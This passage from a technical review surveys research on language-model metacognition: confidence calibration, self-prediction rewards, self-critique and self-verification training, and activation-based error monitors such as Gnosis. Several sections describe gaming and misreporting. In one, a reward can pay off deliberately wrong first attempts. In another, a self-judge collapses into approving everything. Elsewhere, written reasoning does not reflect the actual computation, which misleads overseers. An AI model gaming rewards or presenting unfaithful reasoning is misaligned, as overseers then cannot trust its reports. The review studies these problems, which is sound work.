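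An experiment with the concept lists supports that alternative. Kim and colleagues took concepts with high concept rewards from the MAPR model's lists and gave them as hints to the model trained with GRPO alone. Its average rose from 51.2 to 54.1, closing more than half of the gap between the two models. The same kind of hint did not raise the MAPR model's own average. So the model probably learns some mathematics from MAPR, by seeing which concepts go with right answers. Scoring its pass-rate predictions against solutions to a different problem would help show how much the self-prediction itself contributes.

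### Skipping problems and stopping early

A faster version, MAPR-efficient, uses the predictions to avoid wasted work. It trains normally for 80 steps so that the predictions become reliable. After that, the model writes its predictions before it attempts each problem. If they agree closely and average 0 or 1, the program skips the problem. This step, called predictive gating, loses little because GRPO learns nothing from such problems anyway. DAPO also discards them, but only after the model has written the solutions.

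The program also stops any solution that runs past the predicted length by more than a set margin. On problems the model had not trained on, correct solutions clustered around the predicted length, while wrong ones tended to run longer. With both shortcuts, training reached GRPO's final accuracy 1.28 times as fast, but final accuracy was slightly lower than with full MAPR. The predictions take fairly few tokens, about 18 for every 100 in the solutions.

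The program does not go back to skipped problems, so a problem that the model cannot solve at step 80 stays out of training even if the model could have learned from it at step 200. Kim and colleagues accept this because checking again would use up some of the time they want to save.

A lay summary of *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* on the ICML website presents the method as a path to systems that are "better calibrated and more self-aware". The experiments cover accuracy, training time and how well predictions match results. They do not test whether the solutions reveal what determined the answers, and the reward does not encourage solutions to do so. The model also makes its prediction without seeing a particular solution, so a user can't tell from a predicted pass rate of 50% whether the solution they are reading is correct or which of its steps is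 weak.

### Scoring the plan inside the response

*Metacognition as Reward* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and rewards monitoring that appears in the response itself. The model first makes a numbered list of the facts, rules and constraints it needs. It then writes a short plan, carries it out and gives an answer. If it gets stuck or detects that something is missing, it can add a "lookback" that states what it searched for and what it found.

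Another language model grades the response. The knowledge score is (*k* + *r*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of facts on a prepared list, *k* is how many the model named at the start and *r* is how many it recovered in a lookback. The regulation score is *a*(1 − 0.3*s*), where *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reasoning follows the plan, and *s* is 1 if the model reached its answer by bypassing the plan. A correct answer adds one point. If a response names three of five listed facts, recovers a fourth, follows its plan with a score of 0.9 and answers correctly, it receives 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7. If the model also bypassed the plan to reach its answer, the total falls to 2.43.

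The process scores are worth up to two of the three points, so a wrong answer with a perfect account gets 2.0, the same as a right answer with half the facts named and the plan half followed.

On ten science and medical benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 64.6% before training, 65.0% after DAPO with a reward for correct answers only, and 67.6% after training with Metacognition as Reward. More than 40% of the advantage over DAPO comes from one benchmark, FrontierScience, where the model scored 39.0% with DAPO and 50.0% with Metacognition as Reward. The model trained with Metacognition as Reward also improved in mathematics, which was largely absent from its training data, but scored slightly lower on two logic tests.

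These gains can't be attributed to metacognition alone, because the reward also contains knowledge from a stronger model. GPT-5.1 wrote the lists of required facts and Qwen3.5-397B did the grading, while the DAPO model had only the right answers to learn from. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that the science average was still 66.5% when they removed the reward for correct answers, compared with 63.8% before training and 67.6% with the full reward. When the 9B model was its own grader, the score was 65.9%, though GPT-5.1's lists presumably still helped.

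Metacognition as Reward gives a reader more to inspect than MAPR does, because the model writes out its plan and the facts. On three sets of questions about long documents, the knowledge score rose by an average of 17.2 points and the regulation score by 10.7. But the scores came from Qwen3.5-397B, the same grader used to reward the model in training. The regulation score also compares one part of the model's text with another, so a model that settled on its answer early and then wrote a plan and derivation to match could get full marks. MAPR's pass-rate reward is harder to earn through good presentation, because a program compares the predicted pass rate with a count of actual passes.

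### Training a model to state its confidence

A prediction made before the model answers is of limited use to someone who already has an answer. Training can also target the confidence a model states alongside a particular answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, does this with a squared penalty.

A penalty of this kind might tempt a model to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and assign it zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward removes the temptation. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly *p*, the expected reward is

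*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*²] = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the expected reward doesn't always rise with *p*. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

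They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 points, while training with their reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 3 points. On six other datasets, the error was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21 after training with their reward. That is a clear improvement, but a model with a 21-point error still isn't well calibrated.

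The training data may help explain the difference between 3 and 21. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, a cue that ordinary trivia questions lack.

Later methods change how training adjusts a model's confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes CREDO, which reads confidence from the model's output probabilities so that training can correct it directly. When confidence is sampled as text instead, the figures collapse into a handful of values, and training can adjust them only through a single reward score. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the goal of answering well from that of judging the answer, and reports better calibration with similar or better accuracy on Llama and Qwen models.

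Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then found how accurate the model tended to be at that level of agreement and trained it to state that figure. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 75 points to 4 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy barely changed, because the training answers were the model's own most common ones.

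The skill was narrower than those figures suggest. Training models to state their confidence as a number did not reliably make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or vice versa. If both tasks drew on one internal estimate of confidence, improving one should have helped the other. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

### Accuracy or consistency

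Steyvers and colleagues derived their targets from agreement among samples, so two questions with equal agreement received about the same target even if the model's usual answer was right on one and wrong on the other. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that a model trained on its true accuracy learns to tell such questions apart, but mostly only when they are close to the training data.

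Yax and colleagues fine-tuned ten open-weight models with LoRA and a linear probe to predict, before answering, how much probability the original model would give the correct option. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of each option. The five dataset variants were academic questions and generated arithmetic, each with 4 and with 10 options, and medical questions with 4. The researchers held out whole topics for testing, so a model might train on surgery and pharmacology and then be tested on ophthalmology.

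The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of the increase may come from the change in format, since the untrained models wrote a percentage and the trained ones gave their estimate through the probe.

To find out what the trained models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared their confidence with two quantities. For a question with *M* options, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*:

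accuracy = *p*(correct option)

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first is correct. Its accuracy on the question is 0.05. Its consistency is 1 minus the entropy divided by log 4, which is 1 − 0.428 / 1.386, or about 0.69. If the second option were correct instead, accuracy would be 0.90 and consistency would still be 0.69. A predictor that bases its confidence on consistency would therefore be equally confident in both cases.

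On the medical questions, the confidence of one trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions did. On four-option arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

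The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It used easy multiplication, while the training set included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on the academic and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Confidence on individual questions also tended to be closer to consistency the further the question was from the nearest training questions.

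The two abilities also developed at different times. The models' confidence began to track their consistency early in training. On academic and medical questions, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics. Moving the probe to the middle of the network left consistency tracking intact but removed most of the accuracy tracking, so consistency tracking can't rely only on the answer probabilities at the network's output.

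Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, in which the model uses information about its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, such as a teacher's knowledge of which topics a pupil finds hard. Strictly speaking, the fine-tuned network predicts the behaviour of the model it was fine-tuned from, not its own, because it can no longer answer the questions itself.

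### Errors that a model makes every time

Good calibration can hide this problem. Suppose a model puts about 90% of its probability on one option for each of 100 questions, reports 90% confidence every time and gets 90 right. Like the invented Model A, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On a new subject where the model has learned more misconceptions, it might get only 60 of 100 such questions right and still report 90%.

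Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect errors of this kind from the inside. Its training text includes false claims, which it can absorb as firmly as true ones. Its best evidence that a claim is true may then be the claim's consistency with its other beliefs. They cite a similar result for people, whose confidence in their visual judgments reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

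Their evidence does not extend that far for models that reason before answering. The experiment used small models and did not let them work through a problem first. If a model reliably answers that 17 × 24 is 404, its answer probabilities won't reveal the mistake, but checking the last digit would. A false belief about a historical date or a drug dose is harder to catch by reasoning, because the model has nothing to calculate and may need an outside source.

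*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Before calibration training, most of the model's errors came with high confidence, and afterward most came with low confidence. This is consistent with the findings of Yax and colleagues. An untrained model tends to state high confidence even when its samples disagree, and training can correct all of those cases by teaching it to state lower confidence when they do. The only high-confidence errors left would be those the model repeats in nearly every sample.

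The result raises a question about MAPR's predictions outside mathematics, where Kim and colleagues report the accuracy of solutions but not of pass-rate predictions. If those predictions followed consistency rather than correctness, the model would predict a high pass rate for a problem it always gets wrong in the same way, and predictive gating would skip the problem as trivial. Skipping it would lose little training at that moment, but the model would be highly confident about a problem it never solves.

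### A form of self-prediction that generalises

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) report much wider generalisation in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, but they train for a different target, faithful calibration. This means the model's stated confidence should match the agreement among its sampled answers, whether or not those answers are right.

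Their model writes a confidence score beside each sentence. The program calculates *F*, the share of sentences whose score is close enough to the sampled agreement, and the model separately predicts that share, *F̂*. The quality of its self-assessment is

*Z* = 1 − (*F̂* − *F*)²

If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. For example, suppose three of four sentences match, so *F* is 0.75, and the faithfulness advantage is 0.20. A prediction of 0.75 doubles the advantage to 0.40, while a prediction of 0 raises it only to about 0.29. The method leaves the advantage of other responses unchanged, so an accurate prediction can't make up for low faithfulness.

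They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets that included mathematics and science. On their measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, the averages were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen. Ordinary training raised Qwen's faithfulness to 0.75 on PopQA, but this did not carry over to most of the other datasets. With self-assessment, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets. Both models averaged 0.80 or 0.81 when trained on mathematics, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA.

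These results fit well with those of Yax and colleagues, who found that consistency tracking carries over to new subjects and accuracy tracking mostly doesn't. The training here targeted consistency from the start. Greater faithfulness doesn't necessarily make the confidence a better guide to truth. On Llama, a separate measure of the gap between intrinsic confidence and correctness was 0.33 before training, 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.26 with self-assessment. On Qwen, the gap was smaller with self-assessment than with ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.19 against 0.26.

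## Training a model to criticise and correct its own answers

In self-critique, a model writes a judgement of its own answer and, if it finds fault, a revised answer. The aim is to locate and repair mistakes, whereas a confidence score can only indicate to a user that an answer may be wrong.

### Revision by prompting alone

The early methods involved no training. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), the model answers, writes feedback on its answer and revises it, and can repeat the cycle. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) suits tasks that allow several attempts. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and this text goes into the prompt for the next attempt.

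Both methods seemed to improve models a good deal, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains to flaws in the experiments. Reflexion used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so it never changed an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing with the same help would do almost as well, because each question has five options, and two guesses among the other four would fix half the errors and raise the score to about 88%.

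When the models had to decide for themselves whether to revise, accuracy fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. Asking a model to look for problems also implies that there are some, and a multiple-choice test always offers another plausible option.

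Self-Refine's gain on one writing test came from a feedback prompt that explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Why a model learns to leave its first answer alone

If models can't judge their answers well enough to correct them, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried several ways to train this skill before arriving at a method they call SCoRe. The model attempts each problem twice. Between attempts, it is told that there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there is one.

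Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. After supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones, it scored 52.4% and 54.2%. The researchers then added examples of right answers that should be left unchanged. With these, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its second attempt never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

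Fine-tuning also made the model better at correcting the fixed set of errors in its training data but worse at correcting its own errors, which changed during training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model always practises on its current errors. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow.

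Rewarding only the final answer can give the same score to a model that corrects its mistakes and one that just repeats its first answers. Suppose one model gets 50% of problems right at first, then fixes 40% of its errors and changes no correct answers to wrong ones. Another gets 70% right at first and repeats every answer. Both finish with 70% right, so a reward of 1 for each correct final answer gives both an average of 0.7, even though only the first model has learned to correct mistakes.

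Copying is probably also easier to learn. The untrained Gemini model lost 11.2 points by revising, so it could recover those points by repeating its first answers. To improve on those answers, it would have to learn to find its errors and leave its right answers alone.

### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe trains in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore can't collect the reward by improving its first answer and copying it. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards for being right, and the second also earns a bonus:

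bonus = *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With *α* = 2, the second attempt earns the following:

| First attempt → second attempt | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| right → right | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −2 |

The reviser now averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 on its second attempts, and the copier still averages 0.7. But the bonus also creates an incentive to get the first attempt wrong on purpose, because even with a point for a right first attempt, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn 2. The mathematics results show no sign that the model exploited this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0% whether or not training included the bonus.

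After SCoRe, the second attempt reached 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points over the first. Removing the bonus cut the gain to 2.6 points, and removing the first stage cut it to 2.2. Kumar and colleagues describe the overall effect as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of this improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The model did so on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Another Gemini model, tested on programming problems from HumanEval, improved more at fixing wrong answers. It fixed 15.2% of the problems on its second attempt, up from 7.9% before training.

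Newer reasoning models do much of their checking within a single response. *S²R* (2025) trains this behaviour directly. It first fine-tunes a model on examples of trying a solution, checking it and correcting it, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards either the final result or the individual steps.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checking changes an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and found every point where a response reached a candidate answer. In more than 90% of cases, the text between one candidate and the next did not change the answer. In most models, less than 2% of these passages corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

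A low rate of correction is partly to be expected, because many first answers are right. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is evidence against the idea that they check where checking is needed.

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on responses containing between one and six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, so training on text full of self-checks improved the models' problem solving but did almost nothing for their ability to fix mistakes.

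### Judging answers as a separate training task

Another approach rewards the judgement itself. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes doing this with a 560-billion-parameter open model. Most of the time, reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing tasks. When the model's progress stalls or it settles into a poor strategy, training switches to a verification phase, where it assesses its own recent attempts.

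This phase rewards sound assessments, especially in difficult cases. The team also ties each assessment's influence to the quality of the attempt, to discourage shortcuts that earn reward without improving the model's work. They report faster training and better solutions but give no figure for either.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report measurements of a similar method on much smaller models. Their model attempts a batch of mathematics problems, and a program labels each answer right or wrong. The model then sees a problem with one of its own answers, judges whether the answer is right, and earns a reward if its judgement matches the label. Each batch of answers to judge contains equal numbers of right and wrong ones and leaves out problems the model never solved.

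They compared training on solving alone, on judging alone, and on alternating phases of the two. These are average scores over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Solving only | Judging only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training on judging alone does surprisingly well, given that it never rewards the model for solving anything. The resulting models also wrote much shorter solutions, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens as its solving-only counterpart. Chen and colleagues think the model checks its work only when it has reason to. In support of this, it was better at reaching the right answer from a partial solution in which they had planted mistakes. Alternating training gives a small but useful gain of 0.9 to 2.5 points over solving alone.

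Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. This holds for their smallest model, whose accuracy at judging another model's solutions was 45.6% before training, 46.0% after training on solving and 62.3% after training on judging. For the 7B model, the three figures are 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so training on solving helped almost as much as training on judging. The difference between the two skills may shrink as models improve.

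### The always-yes collapse

Chen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers for a good reason. A critic can score well on an unbalanced set without telling the two apart. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and two critics judge them:

| | Approves everything | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 70 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
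| **Verdicts that are correct** | **70%** | **70%** |
| Approved answers that are right | 70% | 84% |
| Correct verdicts on an equal mix | 50% | 70% |

Both critics judge 70% of answers correctly. Approval from the selective critic raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 84%, while approval from the indiscriminate critic leaves it at 70%. Like the invented Model A, the indiscriminate critic has an AUROC of 0.5. Its accuracy also drops to 50% on an equal mix of right and wrong answers, so training on balanced data does not reward a model for copying it.

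Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the reverse fault in *Critique to Verify*. Their critic, trained mostly on wrong solutions, tended to reject everything, and they too fixed this by balancing the data.

Balancing requires labelled answers. Many tasks have no automatic checker, so one option is to let the model provide its own reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this option in *Soft-SVeRL*. Their method turns a request into a checklist. For example, a request for a short email that mentions a deadline and contains no exclamation marks would produce three items. The model writes a response and judges whether it meets each item, and the share of items it approves determines the reward.

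The model can now raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving worse ones. In the simplest version of this training, it learned to approve nearly everything, which Dash and colleagues call the always-yes collapse. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check exactly, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Once the model approves every response, all attempts earn the same reward, so it can no longer learn from the reward which responses are better.

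They identify two causes. The writer and the judge have the same blind spots, so the model tends to be overconfident about the responses it produces most easily. The two also share weights, so an update that makes the judge more lenient raises the reward just as a better response would.

Another comparison in their results helps separate these causes. When a frozen copy of the original model judged the answers, the writer scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start. Shared blind spots therefore seem enough to stop a model from improving. The steep decline appeared when training could also change the judge.

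The remedy has several parts:

- The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where its repeated verdicts largely agree.
- A penalty lowers the rate of approval on items that received at least one "yes" in responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

With labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty, the IFEval score was 74.8%. A weaker penalty brought it to 75.6%, recent responses to 76.3%, and eight votes instead of three to 77.0%. These runs lasted 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show whether the remedy keeps working over longer training. A separate, stronger judge model worked much better, reaching 85.0% after 500 steps.

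### How far agents can trust their own checks

Models that act on a computer can run a program to see whether it works, which is better evidence than their own opinion. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten of these agents use that evidence. The agents worked on the tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 by typing commands, with three runs per model.

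Luo and colleagues used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and to record what the agent concluded from its later checks. To see whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it, they repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test on the result.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. On average, they detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the right ones. When they reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time, but when they passed a solution, it was right only 51.5% of the time.

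These averages roughly fit the following picture of 100 first solutions:

| | Check reports an error | Check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is wrong (69) | 42 | 27 |
| Solution is right (31) | 3 | 28 |

A pass raises the chance that a solution is right from about 31% to 51%, while a reported error lowers it to about 7%. A pass is weak evidence mainly because most first solutions are wrong. The same quality of checking would make a pass far more trustworthy on easier tasks.

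After detecting a real error, the agents repaired it 49.4% of the time, though the rate ranged from 24% to 76% across models. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last. These agents benefit from checking their work, unlike the 2023 models that had only their own text to work from.

Luo and colleagues also developed a training method to address the weaknesses they found. The model being trained produces a solution, then a stronger model takes over to check and repair it. The first model learns only from that continuation. This raised the success rate on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points across three Qwen3.5 models, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 points from imitating the stronger model's complete runs. This is probably because a model needs practice on mistakes like its own, as Kumar and colleagues found with fixed sets of errors.

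### Whether the model registers an error before writing about it

When a model writes "wait, that's wrong" and then fixes a sum, the sentence may cause the correction, or it may report an error the network had already registered. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by inserting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and letting it continue. They then compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the model's final answer.

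On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of responses. In one example, the error led the reasoning to a total of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of responses. Qwen3-4B did so more often, recovering within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20.1%.

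Phan and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the answers to a public test, or had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh. They found the same pattern on new problems. It also persisted when they hid the question from the model, and when they made it begin its answer by referring to its reasoning. So a model can correct an error without writing a critique.

To look for an internal counterpart, they recorded activations while the models wrote their final answers. They then took the difference between the average activations for responses that had silently recovered from an error and the average for ordinary correct responses. This gave them a "critique vector", a direction in the network's activations. Adding the vector during generation raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B recovered from inserted errors on GSM8K from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered the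 rate to just over 50%. Adding it also raised the models' scores by about 5 points on one test of finding the faulty step in someone else's solution. An internal state can therefore influence whether a critique appears in the text.

This doesn't establish that the network detected the error when it first appeared. The activations come from the final answer, and the model may simply have done the sum correctly at that stage. Hiding the question doesn't rule this out, because the reasoning still contains the numbers 3 and 4. Silent recovery also doesn't show that written corrections have no effect. When Qwen3-4B wrote out a correction, that text became input to every later step and may well have fixed the answer.

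Silent recovery is also much rarer with errors the models make themselves. On unaltered problems, at most 1.9% of responses had wrong reasoning but a right final answer. The model with that rate reasoned wrongly in 17.5% of its responses, so it recovered from about one in nine of its own errors. A network that has learned that 3 + 4 is 7 can easily reject a 6 that someone else inserted, but it has no such advantage when the mistake follows from what it has learned. Yax and colleagues found the same difficulty with models' confidence.

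### What a visible critique shows an overseer

A critique that names a specific fault deserves to be taken seriously, because reported errors in the terminal study were nearly always real and an overseer can check the step it names. Approval is much weaker evidence. Its value depends on how often the model is right in the first place and on whether training has made it lenient, and an overseer can't see either in the text.

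The reasons in a critique are less reliable than its verdict, because training usually checks only the verdict. Yang and colleagues generated their training critiques by showing a model the correct solution and asking it to explain what was right or wrong in another solution. They kept a critique if its final "true" or "false" was correct, so one that blamed the wrong line could still be kept if the solution was wrong.

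Even a sound critique may not affect the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), altering one verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. In another experiment from the paper, a model did not use the checks in its reasoning and answered wrongly every time, until the researchers altered its activations to make it use them. An overseer who read only those checks would have expected the right answers. For reasons like these, *AhaPro* (2026), a test built around moments when a model reconsiders, treats the reasoning text as behaviour to study and does not assume that it reveals the underlying computation.

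The lack of a stated correction is also ambiguous. The models that answered $18 after their reasoning reached $20 did so without noting a correction, so an overseer could easily conclude that they had missed the error, or that the final answer didn't come from the written reasoning.

An agent's tests are more reliable evidence than its commentary on them. If the log contains the commands and their output, an overseer can rerun the commands and check whether they test what the task required. When an agent accepts a wrong solution, these checks can reveal whether the test was too weak or the agent misread a result that showed the fault.

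## Modules that read the network's internal signals

A monitor can read a model's activations directly instead of relying on the model's written critique. Gnosis, a module from December 2025, does this for a whole response at once. Two other designs, the State Stream Transformer and SAGE-nano, change the network itself, and their papers describe the result as metacognition.

### How Gnosis turns activations into a probability

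*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a module with about 5 million parameters that estimates whether a frozen language model's answer is right.

Gnosis reads the model's final-layer hidden state at every token and a set of its attention maps. As the model processes a token, each of its "attention heads" gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from it. An attention map lists one head's weights for the whole text.

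Hidden states and attention maps both grow with the length of the text. A 10,000-token response has 10,000 final-layer hidden states, and each of its attention maps has 100 million entries. Gnosis therefore first compresses both to a fixed size. It reduces the hidden states to 192 summaries, each covering about 52 tokens in this example, and each attention map to a 256-by-256 grid. It uses the maps from only one layer in five.

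One small network then detects patterns among neighbouring hidden-state summaries and condenses the whole sequence into a short list of numbers. A second, separate network summarises each attention map using both the kind of network that recognises images and fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it goes to nearby tokens. It combines these summaries across layers and heads into another short list. A final network joins the two lists and outputs a single probability, *p̂*, that the answer is correct.

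For training, each language model answers about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. A program labels the answers, so no human labels are needed. The loss is −log *p̂* for a right answer and −log(1 − *p̂*) for a wrong one, so a score *p̂* of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20b (20 billion parameters), generating the data and training the module cost about $25.

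### How well it detects errors

On math problems answered by Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, which other researchers had trained to score answers, reached 0.90, and a simple probe on the hidden state of the answer's last token reached 0.86.

Gnosis reuses what the language model has already computed, and took 25 milliseconds per answer. The reward model took 930 milliseconds when answers could run to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 when they could run to 24,000, because it has to process each answer from the beginning. Common fast implementations of attention never store full attention maps, so obtaining them may add overhead that the 25-millisecond figure doesn't include.

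Ghasemabadi and Niu also asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers. These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Model that answered | Test | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 |
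| gpt-oss-20b | mathematics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gemini outperforms Gnosis in three of these eight comparisons, although Ghasemabadi and Niu write that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges. A strong judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers, whereas Gnosis has no knowledge of the subject. It is still impressive that such a small module does better in the other five, including two on MMLU-Pro, which its training data did not cover.

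Methods that separated right from wrong answers well were not always the best calibrated. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to math problems, Gnosis had a calibration error of 9 points, compared with 5 for a simple score based on the spread of the model's token probabilities, though the simple score's AUROC was 0.79.

Gnosis can also score unfinished responses, although it was trained only on complete ones. With 40% of the text available, it was nearly as accurate as at the end. Ghasemabadi and Niu suggest using these early scores to stop attempts that look likely to fail. However, their tests exclude every response without a valid final answer, which removed 36% of Qwen3-8B's mathematics responses. Some of those presumably ran to the length limit, and such attempts are the ones most worth stopping early.

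### Difficulty, wording and other clues

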